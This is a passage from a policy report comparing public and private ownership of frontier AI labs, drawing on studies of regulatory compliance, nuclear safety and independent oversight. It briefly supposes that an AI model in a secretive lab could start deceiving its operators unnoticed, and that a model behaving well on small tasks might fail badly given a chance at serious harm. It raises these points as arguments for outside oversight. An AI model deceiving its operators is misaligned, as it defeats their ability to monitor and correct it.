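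The main bills before Congress focus more on dangerous models than on government misuse. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones without owning any part of the companies. None would override stricter state laws.

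- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards. Companies might therefore not know in advance what would count as dangerous.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The government would not have to rush to stop a release, as it did with Fable 5, because nothing could come out without permission.
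- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

The last of these powers matters most to people who worry about a race. It could slow every American lab at once, which Senator Sanders's fund could not easily do because his bill forbids the fund from coordinating competitors. The draft's evaluators would also see much of what a public shareholder's directors could see. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, by which time several generations of models could have come out.

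None of the three could stop a lab in China, so they would slow frontier AI development only while the American lead lasted.

R Street prefers general regulation to public ownership, but it also warns against licensing, so it would probably object to the MONITOR Act. As its example of the broadcasters suggests, an official who can refuse permission for a model can threaten to do so because the model criticizes the president. A regulator inside the Commerce Department would answer to a member of the president's cabinet. Binding regulation therefore carries some of the same risk of censorship as state ownership. The risk is easier to contain under regulation, because a company can challenge a refusal in court and people can use other models in the meantime.

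A court's ability to protect the company would depend on the wording of the law. Anthropic won under a statute that covered sabotage by an adversary and lost under one that covered manipulation by any person, although the Pentagon acted in much the same way in both cases. If a law let the government block models with specific abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, judges could check whether a model had those abilities. A power to block any model that threatened "national security" would leave a company dependent on the goodwill of officials, as Anthropic was in February.

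## The safety record of publicly owned operators in other industries

No government has taken over a frontier lab, so nobody knows how a state-owned one would respond to a regulator. But governments have long owned power stations, hospitals, waterworks and weapons plants, and researchers have compared some of these with private operators subject to the same laws.

### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

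*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) examines two American laws that treat public and private operators alike. Its Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, 532 of them publicly owned, from 2000 to 2011. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities, about 89 percent of them public, from 2010 to 2013, and each utility served at least 10,000 people. The analysis adjusts for state, year, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and facility size.

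| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any clean-air violation | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air violation | 1 percent less likely | No |
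| Fine for a clean-air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking-water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in violations are small in absolute terms. In a typical year about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean-air rule, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point.

Ownership may not explain all of the gap. When Konisky and Teodoro included every other type of large air polluter, public operators still had more violations, but the difference was no longer significant. Public hospitals and utilities often serve places that private firms avoid, and adjusting for county poverty can't fully correct for that. An earlier study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to water systems, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results agree with theirs.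 Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which usually mean that staff took too few samples or reported them late. Similar failures at an AI lab would matter a great deal, because regulators learn about dangerous behaviour mostly from the labs' own tests and reports.

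Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by what public and private operators each stand to lose. A private utility that needs a new filter can usually pass the cost on to its customers. The manager of a public one has to persuade elected officials to raise water rates, so complying is harder even though the filter costs the same. A public operator also risks less by breaking the rules, since it rarely has competitors and the regulator has few good ways to punish it. The Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically shut down the Navy, and closing a city's waterworks would leave residents without water. Fining the waterworks would take money from the same residents, whom the regulator is supposed to protect.

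Public operators also tend to have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act.

Most of this would apply to a federal AI lab. A fine would move money from one government account to another. If the armed forces and half the civil service relied on the lab's models, a regulator would find it very hard to suspend the models and impossible to close the lab permanently. The lab's director would also have to fund safety staff from the same annual budget that paid for chips. But the percentages would not apply, because they describe routine violations in industries with decades of detailed rules, and frontier labs still have few binding rules.

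Data security may be a closer parallel, since a national lab would have to protect its model weights from the same foreign spies who have stolen other government data. According to a Cato Institute post on the study, the Federal Trade Commission can fine companies heavily for data breaches, while the government's own enormous losses of data to foreign spies have ended few careers. In 2015, for example, officials disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people.

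### Reactors that changed owners

A study of nuclear safety seems at first to add to the evidence for private ownership. From the late 1990s, many states stopped setting the price of electricity sold by power stations, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers (Davis and Wolfram 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners, but Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved.

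However, most of the sellers were private too. In November 2000, Consolidated Edison, a utility listed on the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to sell Entergy two reactors at Indian Point, one of them long closed, for $602 million (Con Edison 2000). One exception was a third reactor at the same site, which belonged to a state authority. Federal regulators approved its sale to Entergy four days after the Con Edison agreement (NRC 2000). The study therefore measures a change from a regulated price to a market price, and provides very little evidence about a change from public to private ownership.

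Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept, which removes industry-wide trends. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence still counts against the fear that profit would make the reactors more dangerous, but the improvement in safety may not be real.

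The proposed explanation is more useful for AI than the result. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in sales every day it is closed. Under the old rules, a utility could recover most of its costs from customers however well its reactor ran, so a shutdown hurt it less. Hausman (2014), in a summary for a London School of Economics blog, stresses that this incentive to avoid shutdowns depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. The incentive would also be weaker for an owner who expected to close the plant soon anyway.

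Like the old utilities, a lab funded by Congress would be paid whether or not its models were running. A private lab loses sales when the government restricts a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But no regulator routinely suspends unsafe AI models, so private labs have only part of the incentive that may have made reactor owners careful.

A more serious difficulty in applying either study to AI is that a good record on small accidents may not predict the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman can count fires but not meltdowns, and so has to assume that plants with fewer small accidents are also less likely to have a catastrophic one. That is plausible for reactors, where many disasters start as ordinary equipment failures. But an AI model that behaved well in thousands of small tasks could still fail badly the first time it had the opportunity to do serious harm.

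### The agency that judged its own bomb factories

The US nuclear weapons complex is the closest historical parallel to a secret national AI project. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, made the weapons and also decided whether the plants were safe. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says that the government kept outside inspectors away during the Cold War to produce as many weapons as possible, and that workers, nearby towns and the environment suffered serious harm.

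US nuclear weapons plants polluted air, soil and water from Washington state to South Carolina over 40 years, according to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Hanford, a Washington site that made plutonium, is the most contaminated in the Western Hemisphere, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026). Its 177 underground tanks came to hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste, and dozens have probably leaked. In 1949 Hanford deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine, apparently to help the military learn to detect Soviet plutonium plants. People who lived downwind learned of the release in 1986.

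Private contractors ran most of these plants for the government. In 1989, the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but no Energy Department official faced charges. Hiring contractors to run a public AI lab can solve the problem of pay, but this case suggests it can also make it less clear who is responsible for safety.

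In 1988, Congress responded to the contamination by creating an outside watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The board can send experts into the plants and issue formal recommendations that the Energy Secretary has to answer, but it cannot order the department to do anything. By AllGov's account, the department had never formally rejected a recommendation. Advice can evidently work when an agency expects Congress and the press to notice a refusal.

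The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has worked less well recently. The law requires five board members, and three make a quorum. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, and its acting chairman left that October, leaving only one member, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. Congress's investigators warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer essentially only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. The White House has still not nominated enough members, according to the Arms Control Association.

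The department has also begun to withhold information. Summers (2025), the board's acting chairman, told Congress that the department had denied none of the board's requests in the first half of 2025. It denied eight in the first half of 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. Some of the denials ended access that the board's staff had held for years, and most followed a March memorandum from the department's leadership. The department also missed a May deadline to explain itself, according to the board's July report (DNFSB, 2026). The board can no longer see schedules of highly hazardous activities, among other things, according to Neugeboren (2026) in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. It also had to abandon a review of the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at Pantex,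 the Texas plant that assembles warheads.

In June 2026 a fire broke out in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The federal safety board counted it as the fourth preventable glove box fire since 2023, and most of the facility's glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression they are supposed to have (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). The board still had a quorum when these fires began, so its lack of one now can't explain all of them. But it is losing access while the Energy Department tries to make more weapons.

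A national AI lab trying to stay ahead of China would have many of the same reasons to exclude outsiders as the nuclear weapons complex. Fewer of its failures would be visible enough to embarrass it, because neighbours can test their water for uranium but can't tell whether a model in a guarded building has started deceiving its operators. The weapons complex shows that removing the profit motive leaves other pressures in place, such as a production target. It doesn't show that a private company would have done better, because no company has ever made nuclear weapons on its own account. NASA also had no shareholders when it dismissed engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares that case with today's warnings about AI.

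### Public operators with good records

The US Navy has run hundreds of reactors since the 1950s without an accident that released harmful amounts of radiation. Its reactor programme largely judges its own safety, so outside regulation isn't the only way to achieve a good record. The programme's director serves for eight years, far longer than most political appointees, and controls everything from the reactor's design to the training of its operators. Crews also have a personal stake in safety because they sleep a few dozen metres from the reactor.

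Public ownership alone can't explain this success. The US Army's small SL-1 reactor exploded in 1961 and killed three people, and the Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents. A public AI lab could copy the director's long term and the strict training. It would be harder to copy how the US Navy learned from building many similar reactors, because every new frontier model can do things the previous one couldn't.

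Britain's railways offer some evidence that a public owner can run a system more safely than a private one. Railtrack, a private company, owned the tracks when a train derailed at Hatfield in 2000 and killed four people. The company had known that the rail was cracked. Its replacement, Network Rail, pays no dividends and has officially been in the public sector since 2014. No passenger died in a train accident between early 2007 and the summer of 2020. But accident rates had been falling under private ownership too, and much of the improvement came from an automatic braking system.

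Even in Konisky and Teodoro's data, the pattern varied. Power plants and hospitals owned by state governments were no more likely than private ones to have ordinary clean-air violations, but there were only about a hundred of these state-owned facilities, too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Could CERN's collider have destroyed the earth?

CERN should be a favourable case for a public laboratory that assesses its own risks, since it has no profits to protect and does no military work. Before its Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. A group of mostly CERN physicists wrote the safety report, and a committee of outside scientists who advise CERN reviewed it.

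The main analysis of black holes, by Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano, had three layers. Several physical theories predict that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar black holes that got stuck in the earth without harming it. If that was also wrong, either a black hole would take longer to consume the earth than the planet will last anyway, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

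Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety report gives the chance of a disaster if its reasoning is sound, and the reasoning might not be. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of disaster is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

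In 1954 weapon designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues also describe a flaw, later corrected by others, in the safety case for an earlier American collider. The safety report treated the earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people would see a surviving planet even in a universe where collisions often destroy planets. The collider had been running for five years before anyone pointed this out. The corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, so the flaw made no practical difference.

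Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from CERN's collider. To stay within that limit, even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume the chance was that low without a further argument.

This is the weakest part of their case, because nobody knows how to estimate that number. Most mistakes a physicist could make about black holes wouldn't end with one destroying the planet, so 0.15 percent may be far too high. The collider has run for years without harm, but that proves little, since we would almost certainly have seen the same result if the risk were one in a million.

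The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and a lab's estimate of 10 percent would stay close to 10 percent after the correction. It would matter much more if a lab, public or private, called its new model almost certainly safe. Suppose the lab put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000. If its argument had a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw meant a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the corrected figure would be about one in 900. A 10 percent chance of a flaw seems generous to the lab, because nobody has a theory of AI behaviour as reliable as the physics behind the collider. AI developers also have no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused collisions like CERN's throughout the universe for billions of years.

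Ord and colleagues recommend having independent teams repeat the calculations and splitting the assessment between a "blue" team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show the danger is real. CERN's critics could check its reasoning from published papers, but independent teams would need access to the model itself to check a frontier lab's reasoning properly, and a military project would be especially reluctant to give them that access.

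### Separating the operator from the regulator

The usual remedy for self-assessment is to give safety decisions to a separate body. The United States did this for civilian nuclear power in 1974. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and licensed reactors. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell 1992) explains that Congress gave the development work to what became the Energy Department and the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

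The mostly private nuclear power industry has a much stronger regulator than the government's own weapons plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse or suspend a licence, while the board that oversees the weapons plants can only give advice. The NRC has also restrained a public operator. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shut down all its working reactors after the NRC raised safety concerns, and one of them stayed closed until 2007. TVA's customers still had electricity because it had other power stations. Similarly, a government that had several AI labs, or also bought models from private companies, could more easily accept a long shutdown than one that relied on a single lab.

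A separate oversight agency is not enough if the same president controls both it and the operator. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can leave an independent board without a quorum by firing one member (Bureaucracy Times, *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off*, 2026). Staff cuts can also weaken oversight. Newhouse reports that congressional investigators found this had happened with the security of nuclear materials (*Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, 2026).

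One way around this is to give enforcement powers to a different level of government. In 1992 Congress allowed states to fine federal sites that break hazardous-waste laws, which gave Washington state more leverage over Hanford. Congress could similarly let California enforce its AI safety law against a federal lab, though Congress would probably resist doing so if the lab did military work. International inspectors would be even more independent, but they would need a treaty to give them access.

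Congress could also set an automatic penalty for withholding information. The weapons board can complain when the Energy Department withholds a document, but the plant keeps running. An AI regulator would have more leverage if the law stopped a training run until the lab handed over its test results.

Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that doubling the experience of inspectors at American nuclear plants raised the staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. The gain is small, and the study measured training rather than accidents. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French reactors, which a state-controlled company runs, made managers report incidents more fully but did not make them take more care. A closely watched public lab might therefore report more incidents than a secretive private one without being any less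 safe.

An AI regulator would have trouble finding experienced inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could recruit from dozens of utilities, the Navy and university engineering departments. If the government nationalized every frontier lab, nearly everyone who knew how to train a frontier model would work for the operator, and the regulator would have to hire its experts from the organization it was supposed to inspect.
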